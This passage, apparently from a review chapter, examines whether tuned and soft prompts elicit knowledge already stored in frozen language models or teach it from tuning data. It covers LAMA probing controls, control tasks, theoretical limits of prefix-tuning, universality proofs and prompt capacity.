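A prompt's wording can greatly affect its score. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that a model might fail on "Obama is a … by profession" but succeed on "Obama worked as a …". By collecting and combining such variants, they raised the LAMA score from 31.1% to 39.6%. Liu and colleagues found a larger gain when they asked BERT which country a place is in. The prompt "X is located in which country?", followed by a blank, scored 31.4%, and adding the word "In" before the blank raised this to 51.1%. One extra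 word can't encode the countries of hundreds of places, and the most common answer in the tuning data is right for fewer than 3% of them, so BERT must have stored many of these facts already.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) automated the search for prompt wording. The program starts with a row of placeholder tokens, uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would make the correct answers more probable, tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. The prompts it finds are strange. The best one for judging film reviews with RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed after the review. On LAMA, AutoPrompt scored 43.3%. Shin and colleagues still described prompting as giving a lower bound on the model's knowledge, and contrasted it with training a classifier, which may learn the task by itself.

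But AutoPrompt also learns from examples, using 1,000 labelled facts per relation to choose its words. Five tokens from BERT's vocabulary of about 29,000 can carry roughly 74 bits, and specifying a single answer takes only 15. A prompt can therefore encode the most common answer for a relation, even if nobody reading it would notice. A soft prompt of five vectors can store far more, because it has 3,840 adjustable numbers in this version of BERT.

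### What the tuning facts give away

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, first built a stronger method, OptiPrompt, and then asked whether anyone could trust its scores. OptiPrompt trains a separate soft prompt for each relation. In its basic form, the prompt vectors stand between the subject and the blank, and the usual soft-prompt training makes the correct one-token answers as probable as possible. Each relation had 800 tuning facts and 200 more for choosing the best version of the prompt, and none of them appeared in LAMA. On BERT with 110 million weights, handwritten prompts scored 31.1%, AutoPrompt 42.2% and OptiPrompt 48.6%, averaged over the relations. (AutoPrompt's score differs slightly from the original one, probably because of a difference in vocabulary.)

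By the usual argument, BERT would now have to know at least 48.6% of the facts. That assumes that facts about some subjects say nothing about others. Learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone to guess where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues checked this by fitting two very simple programs to the tuning facts, without any language model. One always gives the most common answer for the relation, and it scored 17.3%. The other, a Naive Bayes classifier, also uses the words w₁, w₂ and so on in the subject's name. It chooses the answer

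$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o}\; P(o \mid r)\prod_{i} P(o \mid w_i)$$

where P(o | r) reflects how common the answer o is for the relation r, and P(o | wᵢ) how strongly each word goes with that answer. This program scored 24.6%, more than three quarters of what BERT achieved with handwritten prompts.

Naive Bayes reached 62.0% on manufacturers, even though the most common manufacturer is right for only 8.9% of products. A few Chevrolets in the tuning set are enough to link the word "Chevrolet" to the manufacturer, and the link also works for Chevrolet models that aren't in the tuning set. Similarly, an organisation with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. Such patterns help much less with birthplaces. A program can learn that some cities are more common and that certain names go with certain places, but when Zhong and colleagues trained a network with random weights on the birthplace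 facts, it got only 6.4% of the test facts right.

### Random weights and random embeddings

To find out whether soft prompts exploit these patterns, Zhong and colleagues trained OptiPrompt on two damaged versions of BERT. In the random-model control, they replaced all the weights with random numbers, so every correct answer had to come from the tuning facts. In the random-embedding control, they randomized only the table of word vectors and kept the trained layers. This removes BERT's information about individual words, but two subjects with "Chevrolet" in their names still share a vector, so a prompt can use the link. They also fine-tuned both damaged networks to see how much a more powerful method could learn. Averaging their results over the 41 relations gives the following scores.

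| Method | Trained BERT | Random embeddings | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 25.8% | 21.0% |

A soft prompt attached to a network with no knowledge got about a sixth of the facts right, mostly by making the network give the most common answer. In a separate comparison, three other models scored between 44.6% and 52.7% with their trained weights and between 16.9% and 19.6% with random ones.

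OptiPrompt's gain over handwritten prompts is 17.5 points, close to the 16.6% it reached with random weights. What the prompt learned from the tuning facts could therefore account for nearly all of the gain, or for very little if BERT already gave the same answers with handwritten prompts. Both cases appear in the results for individual relations.

| Relation | Handwritten prompt | OptiPrompt | OptiPrompt, random weights |
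|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 25.4% | 86.3% | 72.3% |
| Religion | 0.6% | 76.5% | 53.7% |
| Genre | 0.8% | 63.6% | 55.3% |
| Country of citizenship | 0.0% | 47.1% | 10.0% |
| Country of a place | 31.3% | 57.8% | 1.9% |
| Capital | 62.1% | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| Place of birth | 21.1% | 20.6% | 0.3% |

The largest gains are in relations where one answer dominates. Antarctica, for example, is the right answer to 72% of the questions about continents. Accuracy did not improve at all for capitals and birthplaces, where guessing a common answer almost never works. Zhong and colleagues suspect that very few prompts work well for capitals and that these are hard to find through training, so BERT may store more capitals than the tuned prompt retrieved.

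The two country relations support the opposite reading. The handwritten sentence for citizenship was "X is … citizen", where a word such as "Danish" fits the blank, but LAMA's answers are country names. The sentence "X is a citizen of …", from the collection by Jiang and colleagues, scored 41.5%, so a better sentence alone was enough for most of the 47-point gain. For the country of a place, adding "In" to the prompt had already brought BERT most of the way to OptiPrompt's score.

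Tuning can raise a score while making an individual answer worse. For example, BERT completed "Snowdon is located in …" with "Wales". This is true, since Snowdon is a Welsh mountain, but it counts as wrong because the relation is about continents. With OptiPrompt, BERT's answer became "Antarctica".

### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA's 34,039 facts by whether the tuning set could have supplied the answer. They called a fact easy if Naive Bayes or either of the fine-tuned damaged networks got it right. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

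| Facts | Handwritten | Mined and paraphrased sentences | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. After weighting by group size, hard facts account for roughly a third of its total gain. AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on the easy facts and 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement was on facts it could have learned from the tuning set.

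The 8.7 points are good evidence of elicitation. With OptiPrompt, BERT answered that Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo and William Lyon Mackenzie King in Ottawa, whereas with AutoPrompt it had answered Copenhagen and Montreal. A few vectors trained on other people's workplaces are unlikely to have contained either answer. The hard score may understate how much knowledge tuning elicited. Nearly all facts with the most common answer count as easy, so a prompt that favours this answer loses points on the hard ones. For musicians and their instruments, OptiPrompt raised the easy score from 7.8% to 88.1% but lowered the hard score from 7.5% to 1.4%, presumably because BERT answered "piano" nearly every time.

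However, a fact counts as hard only because three particular programs failed to predict it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a better learner might have found other patterns in the same 800 examples. A prompt can also help by narrowing the choice of answers. On hard facts about religion, the score rose from 1.4% to 53.0%. The tuning set shows which religions come up as answers, so BERT only has to pick from a short list. A vague association between a name and a region may be enough for that. The association comes from BERT, but it is weaker knowledge than LAMA's definition suggests.

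The soft prompt may not have learned the easy facts from the tuning set either. With handwritten prompts, the model already got 41.5% of them right, and 94.7% of those about manufacturers. The gains on both easy and hard facts may come partly from eliciting knowledge already in the model and partly from teaching it answers from the tuning set.

### Why a random network is a weak control

The division into easy and hard facts depends on how well a damaged network learns, and networks with random weights learn poorly. A prompt search can pick up more from the tuning facts when the network is trained, because a trained network responds to words in an orderly way that the search can exploit. AutoPrompt got nothing right with random weights, but with trained BERT it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for the position a person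 held made BERT answer "bishop" for every subject in the test. Even adding "a" after "has the position of" in a handwritten sentence raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, when the correct share was 27.3%.

Soft prompts have the same problem. On a network with random weights, OptiPrompt scored 8.9% on manufacturers, exactly what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Fine-tuning the same random network on the same facts reached 70.2%. The soft-prompt control therefore missed most of what the tuning set could teach.

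Tuning a soft prompt might teach a trained network much more than a randomly initialized one, because the trained network's layers already separate names, topics and types of words. Tuning then only has to attach answers to those distinctions. Some of the answers could be new to the model, and a random-model control would not detect this kind of learning.

### Control tasks

Researchers had met a similar difficulty with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the vectors encode the property, or only that the probe has learned the task. They proposed training the same probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label. If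 "dog" happens to get the label "verb", it keeps that label in every sentence. The model can't have learned these labels beforehand, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang then compare the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On vectors from ELMo, an early language model, the simplest kind of probe correctly predicted 97.2% of word classes and 71.2% of the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe could learn nearly any set of labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered the random-label score to 80.6% but barely changed the word-class score, which was 97.2%. Training on fewer sentences also made probes more selective for word classes, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a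 long list of arbitrary labels.

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) applied both kinds of control to prefixes, the trained vectors that act at every layer. The researchers trained a 200-position prefix to make GPT-2 identify a word's class, then repeated this with random labels and with random weights.

| Network | Real word classes | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | 94.3% | 74.5% |
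| GPT-2 with random weights | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Most common answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |

When GPT-2's weights were random, the prefix learned almost nothing beyond the most common answer. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that prefixes learn little by themselves and that GPT-2 does encode word classes. But the trained GPT-2 with a prefix also got 74.5% of the random labels right, and it can't have encoded those in advance. This surprised Li and colleagues, who suggest that vectors at every layer can build on the information in a trained network but are hindered by the noise in a random one.

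This is direct evidence that a random-model control can underestimate what tuning teaches. The conditions favoured memorising, because the prefix contained well over a million numbers and the training set had 116,000 examples. OptiPrompt, which trained a few thousand numbers on 800 facts, would probably memorise far less. Even so, a random model's failure to learn something doesn't show that a trained model already knew it.

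Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that random labels turn control tasks into pure memorising. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has one label everywhere. A probe's score on such a task is therefore a poor guide to how much of the real task it could learn by itself. Pimentel and colleagues preferred to remove information from the model's vectors, which is the idea behind the random-model control.

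Recent work on probes still uses control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random word classes much as Hewitt and Liang did. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to reasoning, with probes that predict which internal states from a chain of thought will recover the correct answer when inserted into the model's computation. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control for this gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an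 average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A shuffled control needs more care with soft prompts, because random answers for the tuning subjects can't carry over to test subjects that never appear in the tuning set. The prompt will fail on those test subjects however much it can memorise. The random answers therefore have to depend on something both groups share, such as the brand in a product's name or the main verb in a step.

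### Test answers that the tuning set never contained

Researchers can also change the test facts instead of the model or the labels. In Qin and Eisner's harder test, none of the correct answers appeared in the tuning set, so favoring answers that were common in that set could not help. BERT's score rose from 18.9% to 23.0%, a gain of 4.1 points, compared with 16.6 on the ordinary test. The larger BERT gained 3.2 points on the harder test and 12.2 on the ordinary one. For both models, the gain on the harder test was about a quarter of the gain on the ordinary test.

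That quarter can't come from common answers or from links between a word and a particular answer, as with Chevrolet. Some of it may still come from general strategies, such as copying a word from the subject's name. It also isn't a clean estimate of how much knowledge tuning elicited, because training makes the answers in the tuning set more probable, and those answers are always wrong in this test. This control can't be used for yes-or-no questions, because both answers have to appear in both sets.

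### Soft prompts compared with models that receive a graph

Petkar and colleagues (2025) used soft prompts as a control in *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, a study of graph-language models. In these models, a special encoder processes a network of linked items, such as papers that cite each other, and passes the result to a language model as a few vectors. To test whether the graph makes a difference, Petkar and colleagues replaced these vectors with ordinary prompt vectors that carry no information about the links.

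On four of six standard datasets, the soft prompt scored within two points of the better graph-language model, with both using Llama 3 8B. On product reviews about computers, for example, it scored 74.3% and the graph model 76.1%. On Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of research papers, it scored 28.7% and 18.2%, while the graph model scored 86.7% and 53.2%. Petkar and colleagues conclude that these two datasets depend on the links between papers. But the soft-prompted model was given the title and abstract of each Cora paper, which would often reveal whether the paper is about reinforcement learning, so the tuning may have failed.

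CLEGR, another test from the same paper, contains questions about 1,000 invented underground railway networks, such as how many stations lie between two others. Plain soft prompts matched the graph models here too. However, every model, including the soft-prompted ones, received the whole network as text. The graph encoder added little to that text, and the soft prompt did not have to make up for a missing graph.

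Invented networks are useful for studying latent knowledge because no model can have memorised their stations, so tuning can only bring out or teach the skill of working out the answers. Petkar and colleagues also tested how well the prompts transfer. On reasoning questions about invented computer networks, Llama 3 scored 48.2% with a soft prompt tuned on computer networks and 30.9% with one tuned on railways. Matching the tuning set to the test therefore raised the score by 17 points. This gain could have come from question types, answer formats or patterns in the answers.

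The difference was much larger when the categories changed. A soft prompt for sorting text about computer products scored 6.0% on photographic equipment, below the 8.3% expected from random guessing, while one tuned on photographic equipment scored 74.9%. The prompt for computer products scored higher on a dataset of history products, at 43.6%, but a prompt tuned on that dataset scored 85.0%. Much of the benefit of tuning was therefore specific to the categories in the tuning set.

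### Controls for a convincing study

A study that attributes a gain to latent knowledge should show that the gain could not have come from the tuning set. It needs several controls, because each one misses something.

| Control | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, and a simple classifier trained on the tuning set | Patterns that need no language model | Subtler patterns |
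| The same tuning with random weights, plus fine-tuning of that network | What the examples can teach a network with no knowledge | Learning that requires a trained network |
| The same tuning of the trained model on arbitrary labels | How much the prompt can memorise | Learning of general rules |
| Test items whose answers or patterns are absent from the tuning set | Whether the gain survives without them | Knowledge that training towards other answers suppresses |
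| Better written prompts, including ones with examples from the tuning set | Whether the gain required training at all | Knowledge that no one has found the words for |

The ideal comparison would be a model with the same command of language but no knowledge of the subject. Training one from scratch is expensive, but a researcher could make a similar comparison by inventing a relation between fictional people and places, with the same share of common answers and the same links between names and answers as the real one. The researcher would tune a soft prompt for the trained model on some of these invented facts and test it on the rest. Any success would have to come from the tuning set, and the model would be as good a learner as in the real experiment, unlike a random network.

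For comparison on TaskLAMA, Yuan and colleagues reported only the score for always answering "no dependency". An equivalent test would use invented procedures whose steps are made-up actions, with an order as predictable from the wording as it is in real tasks. If a soft prompt raised PaLM's accuracy on unseen invented procedures nearly as much as it did on the real tasks, the original gain could be explained without latent knowledge of everyday tasks.

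## What can a soft prompt make a frozen model do?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the design of a transformer limits what extra input vectors can change. Each layer has an attention part, in which every token collects information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A soft prompt adds vectors for the tokens to collect information from, but the weights that control the collecting stay fixed. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) works out the consequences, and its result is the main theoretical argument that soft prompts elicit skills instead of teaching them. Several proofs count against this argument by showing that a suitable transformer can do almost anything with the right prompt.

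### One attention layer

Each layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. A head computes a score $z_{ij}$ for how relevant token j is to token i, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Its output for token i is a weighted average of vectors $v_j$, one for each token:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{z_{ir}}},\qquad t_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Suppose a researcher puts one prompt vector in front of the text. In the first layer, the scores between the original tokens stay the same, because each depends only on the two tokens and the frozen weights. The sum in the denominator simply gains one more term. If token i now gives a share $\alpha_i$ of its attention to the prompt vector, all its other weights shrink by the same factor:

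$$A'_{ij}=(1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij},\qquad \frac{A'_{ij}}{A'_{ik}}=\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}}$$

Suppose a token gives attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three tokens. If the prompt vector takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first token still gets twice as much attention as the second and six times as much as the third, and no prompt vector can change those ratios.

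The head's new output is

$$t'_i=\alpha_i\,v_0+(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$$

where $v_0$ comes from the prompt vector and is the same for every text. The prompt therefore pulls the output towards a fixed point. The text affects how strong the pull is, but not where it leads. With m prompt vectors there are m such points, and the pull can be towards any mixture of them. Petrov and colleagues found that LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, made little use of this freedom, because it divided its attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction. It changes the weights behind the scores, so it can make the third token the most important one.

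### What changes in deeper layers

From the second layer on, the prompt has already altered the vectors that the layer receives, so the scores between tokens can change too. Petrov and colleagues analysed a simplified case with two attention layers and nothing between them. If H is the frozen matrix that compares tokens in the second layer, the new score is, up to a constant factor,

$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,v_0^{\top}Hv_0+\alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^{\top}Hv_0+\alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,v_0^{\top}Ht_j+(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^{\top}Ht_j$$

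The third term can raise the score of every token that has a certain property. If the term multiplies the third token's weight by twelve before the head rescales the weights to sum to 1, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.29, 0.14 and 0.57, and the third token gets the most attention. A soft prompt can therefore change what a model attends to, but not in the first layer.

The last term is the original comparison between the two tokens, and the prompt can only scale it. Fine-tuning can replace H, creating a new rule for which tokens belong together. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts are probably less flexible than fine-tuning in deep models too. The formula doesn't prove this, because the shares $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$ depend on the tokens, so the prompt's terms can also vary from pair to pair. Real models also have feed-forward layers between the attention layers, which can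 turn a simple shift into a complicated change.

### Sorting numbers with a trained prefix

Petrov and colleagues tested their argument on small transformers they trained themselves. They used prefixes, which add trained vectors at every layer, so a soft prompt should also fail wherever a prefix of the same length can't succeed.

The first model had a single attention head and had learned to sort ten digits into ascending order. The researchers then tried to use a prefix to make it sort them in descending order. When producing the first number of its answer, the model attended to the smallest digits, and the prefix could not redirect its attention to the largest.

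The other models had learned four tasks: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each and adding two to each. Nothing in the input showed which task to do, so a one-layer model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one vector was enough to make it do the chosen task nearly every time. Deeper models then had to learn two tasks they had never seen, one that combined sorting the numbers with adding one to each, and another that replaced each number with a count of how often it occurred.

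| Tasks in original training | New task | Trained prefix | Training some or all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort up | Sort down | 0% | 85% |
| Four tasks, mixed | One of the four | 90–98% | – |
| Four tasks, mixed | Sort up and add one | 93% | – |
| Four tasks, mixed | Count repeats | 0–1% | 92% |

In counting repeats, a low-rank update scored 92%, while a prefix with exactly as many trained parameters scored 0%, so the prefix's small size does not explain its failure.

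The second row is a very clear case of elicitation. The third is harder to classify, because the model scored 0% on the combined task before tuning but could already do both parts of it. Petrov and colleagues count it as combining existing skills. By Li and Liu's definition, it could be creation if the model could not have combined those skills before tuning. A soft prompt that only draws on existing skills can therefore produce an ability that the model never had as a whole.

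A score of 0% also doesn't prove that no suitable prefix exists, because the training may have failed to find it. Petrov and colleagues wrote in October 2023 that these methods "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns", but changed this to "may not be able to" in the version published in 2024. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since they only had a derivation for one layer, a partial analysis of two and some tests on small models.

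### Transformers that a prompt can fully control

Petrov and colleagues also built a transformer in which one prompt vector can set the answer to every one-token question. The vector is a table of answers. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the vector (2/4, 1/4, 4/4, 3/4) means that the answer to token 1 is token 2, to token 2 is token 1, to token 3 is token 4, and to token 4 is token 3. There are 4⁴ = 256 such tables, and a single written token could select only four of them. The network looks up the answer the same way whatever the table contains, so it never needs a new attention pattern.

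In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that, for any permitted error, one transformer can approximate every smooth function from input sequences to output sequences, given a suitable prompt for each. Smooth here means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. Wang and colleagues then assign each function a prompt that identifies it and build a network that stores the outputs of all of them.

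The number of possible functions grows very quickly with the number of possible inputs and outputs. If inputs and outputs are single numbers with ten possible values, there are 10¹⁰ functions. If they are pairs of such numbers, there are 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰. A prompt that selects one of these must carry about 664 bits, the same amount needed to write out the function's 100 answers. If a network contains every possible function, a prompt needs as much information to select the right one as it would to teach it. Selection is evidence of latent knowledge only if the model contains far fewer functions.

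*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) gives a construction that doesn't need this catalogue. Each prefix vector holds a sample input and its correct output. The attention head averages these outputs, giving the most weight to the samples closest to the actual input. In this way, one head can approximate any continuous function of a single input vector on a sphere. For sequences of T vectors, T + 2 layers are enough. However, the prefix may have to be extremely long. On an eight-dimensional sphere, the length that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the 378th power of 1/error, so halving the error multiplies the length by about 10¹¹³. Petrov and colleagues note that a shorter prefix might be enough.

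*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later showed that even a transformer with one layer and one attention head can be universal for smooth functions on sequences. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function with the right prompt.

All these results are about transformers that someone designs for the purpose. In symbols, with g for the network, f for the target function and ε for the permitted error, they establish the first of these statements but not the second:

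$$\exists\,\theta\;\;\forall f\;\;\exists P:\; d\big(g_{\theta}([P;\cdot]),f\big)\le\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \forall f\;\;\exists P:\; d\big(g_{\theta_0}([P;\cdot]),f\big)\le\varepsilon$$

The mathematician chooses the weights θ in the first statement, but in the second the weights θ₀ are those of a particular pretrained model such as PaLM, and the statement may be false. Petrov and colleagues give the extreme case of a feed-forward layer full of zeros, which would destroy all information about the input, and no prefix could restore it. They describe their own universal model as "constructed rather than trained", and think it highly unlikely that training on real data would produce the version for sequences. The universality proofs therefore show that a prompt can teach some transformers a new function, but not how much it can teach a given language model.

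### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang and colleagues also proved limits for shallow transformers whose weights are fixed, and one of them follows almost directly from the attention formula. Take two inputs that end in the same token but need different outputs there. In the first layer, the prompt pulls this token's output towards the same point $v_0$ in both cases. If the untuned outputs are $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the feed-forward part needs $r_1$ and $r_2$ to give the right answers, then

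$$v_0=t_1+\frac{r_1-t_1}{\alpha_1}=t_2+\frac{r_2-t_2}{\alpha_2}$$

for some shares α₁ and α₂ between 0 and 1. The point $v_0$ must therefore lie both on the line from $t_1$ through $r_1$ and on the line from $t_2$ through $r_2$. In a space with many dimensions, two lines usually don't meet. A longer prompt only moves the common point, so it doesn't help.

Wang and colleagues built three such pairs of examples for a one-layer transformer with ten-dimensional vectors. Beyond a certain length, adding more prompt vectors no longer reduced the error. Fine-tuning the feed-forward part, or giving it a low-rank update, brought the error almost to zero. They also proved that some sets of n examples need at least n prompt vectors in a one-layer model, provided n is smaller than the vectors' dimension. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* gives a lower bound on the number of prompt vectors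 that a transformer with one layer and one head needs to memorise an arbitrary dataset. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the input and the precision required.

The limit is much weaker for deeper models. If every layer changes its input only gently, the network is invertible, so different inputs never produce exactly the same output. No prompt can then fit examples that require identical outputs. But the condition fails if the prompt vectors are large enough, and Wang and colleagues saw the soft prompt grow steadily larger when they tuned LLaMA 7B. Invertibility also matters little for yes-or-no questions, because two inputs can both get the answer "yes" without producing identical probabilities.

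### Prompts as evidence about hidden variables

Another line of theory starts from the text a language model trains on. In *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (2021), Wei, Xie and Ma assume that a hidden Markov model generates this text. A hidden Markov model moves through a series of states, each of which depends on the one before, and each state produces a word according to its own probabilities. The reader sees the words but not the states, which in a film review might represent praise, criticism or plot summary.

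Wei, Xie and Ma also assume that the language model predicts words with exactly the right probabilities, and that the label for a task depends on how probable each hidden state is, given the text. A simple classifier trained on the model's predictions can then recover the label, as long as no hidden state's word probabilities are a combination of those of other states. With a trained soft prompt added, only the states that matter for the task have to meet this condition, because the prompt can make the others improbable.

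Suppose, for example, that a text has one hidden state throughout, which is praise, criticism or advertising. Praise and advertising each produce a cheerful word 80% of the time, and criticism does so 20% of the time. The task is to tell whether praise is more probable than criticism.

| | Praise | Criticism | Advertising | Chance of a cheerful word | Same, with advertising ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
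| Text A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 62% | 44% |
| Text B | 70% | 30% | 0% | 62% | 62% |

Without a prompt, the model makes the same prediction for both texts, although their correct labels differ. With a prompt that rules out advertising, the predictions differ, and a classifier can label any text with a prediction above 50% as praise. The prompt contains no information about either text. The model had already computed the probability of each state, but the effect of advertising on its predictions hid the difference between the texts.

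This is the most detailed account of how a soft prompt could elicit latent knowledge. However, it assumes that the model already has the knowledge, and Wang and colleagues point out that the account applies only to text from hidden Markov models. It explains why a frozen model could fail a task and then succeed with a soft prompt, but doesn't show whether this happened in PaLM.

### Coin flips and Bayesian prediction

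Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, also treat a prompt as evidence. A network that learns to predict sequences from many different sources comes to behave like a Bayesian predictor. It starts with a probability for each possible source τ and updates it after reading the prompt s:

$$P(\tau\mid s)\;\propto\;P(s\mid\tau)\,P(\tau)$$

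A long enough prompt can make the model an ideal predictor for one source τ, provided the source's prior probability P(τ) is above zero, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

Genewein and colleagues tested this with coin flips, for which they could calculate the ideal predictions. They trained small networks on coins with every possible bias, then tuned soft prompts of six vectors for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The prompted networks predicted this coin as well as possible. None of the 64 possible prompts of six actual flips did as well, because none brings an ideal predictor to 20%. If it starts with all biases equally likely, an ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n flips. One head in six flips gives 25% and no heads gives 12.5%, and either way the coin's bias remains uncertain.

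The second target was a coin drawn with equal chance from a pair, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. After seven heads in ten flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of almost 80%, because the coin is almost certainly the one that favors heads. A predictor that starts with every bias equally likely gives 67%. No soft prompt, even one with 25 vectors, could make the trained networks predict this pair ideally, although full fine-tuning and low-rank updates could. Evidence can concentrate an even spread of belief around one bias, but it can't split that spread into two separate peaks.

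The networks had seen both kinds of coin in training, so a gap in their training doesn't explain the failure. The coin experiment shows that a model can have all the component skills for a task and still be impossible to adapt fully with a prompt. It is an exception to Petrov and colleagues' suggestion that if a prefix fails on a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills for it.

It's also unclear which tasks count as new for a large language model. Genewein and colleagues exclude only tasks that are "substantially" different from anything in training, and admit that this is hard to judge when nobody knows exactly what the model learned. They also consider an idealised predictor that gives some probability to every computable pattern. A prompt can make this predictor approximate any computable source, though it may need to be very long. The more a model has learned about how to learn,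 the less the Bayesian limit restricts what a prompt can teach it.

### Soft prompts for untrained networks

The Bayesian account describes what a prompt can do with a trained predictor, but Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for networks with random weights. With a prompt of six vectors, an untrained one-layer transformer came close to ideal predictions both for the pair of coins and for coins of every bias. The second task required it to estimate each coin's bias from the flips so far, so the prompt had turned a random network into one that learned from its input. Its predictions quickly worsened beyond 50 flips, the length of the tuning sequences. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time.

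This result counts against the view that soft prompts only elicit existing knowledge, because a random network has no knowledge of coins. It also seems to conflict with earlier random-model controls. Li and colleagues found that a random GPT-2 with a tuned prefix classified words barely better than always giving the most common answer. But the tasks are very different. Coin flips have only two symbols, and an attention layer with random weights may already roughly average the flips, from which a prompt can get the proportion of heads. Classifying words depends on thousands of facts about vocabulary and grammar. Genewein and colleagues also had 256,000 sequences for tuning.

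Li and colleagues' explanation, that a prefix builds on what the network already computes, fits both results. A prompt can teach a network a great deal if the network already computes useful intermediate results, whether or not they came from training. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) also studies universality in random networks, where it would not be evidence for or against latent knowledge.

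### How much fits into one vector?

A soft prompt can hold a lot of new information. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) adapted soft-prompt tuning by training one vector per text to make a frozen model reproduce that text. They counted a text length as successful if the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly, given the vector and the correct preceding tokens.

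A single vector was enough to make a frozen Llama 3.1 8B reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book. Because the books might have been in the training data, Kuratov and colleagues also tested fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, and again reached 1,568 tokens. The limit was 792 tokens for sequences of random words, which no model could have memorized or predicted, so at least in this case the prompt must have supplied the content.

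The number of tokens a model can reproduce from a vector depends on how well it can predict the text without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was about 4,900 bits for books, 4,800 for fan fiction and 4,500 for random words, or about 7% of the 65,536 bits that a vector of this size could nominally hold. Better models can usually reproduce more text from a vector. Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, could reproduce 80 tokens of book text, and Llama 3.2 1B could reproduce 512. Capacity also grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and with 16 of them Llama 3.2 1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens.

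*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that any given transformer can learn only a limited amount of new information from a prompt, however long the prompt is. The number of separate items the transformer can memorise grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. A linear limit can still allow a lot of information, since Kuratov and colleagues stored 1,568 tokens in a single vector.

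These capacities are large compared with an ordinary tuning set. The yes-or-no answers for TaskLAMA's roughly 24,000 training pairs amount to at most 24,000 bits. If ten vectors in PaLM could hold as much as ten in Llama 3.1 8B, they could hold about 49,000 bits, enough for every answer. The soft prompt's size therefore doesn't rule out that it stored the answers, but it doesn't show that it did. Reproducing one fixed text is easier than finding the right answer to each of 24,000 questions, and the test tasks were different from the training tasks.

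### Can a soft prompt add knowledge?

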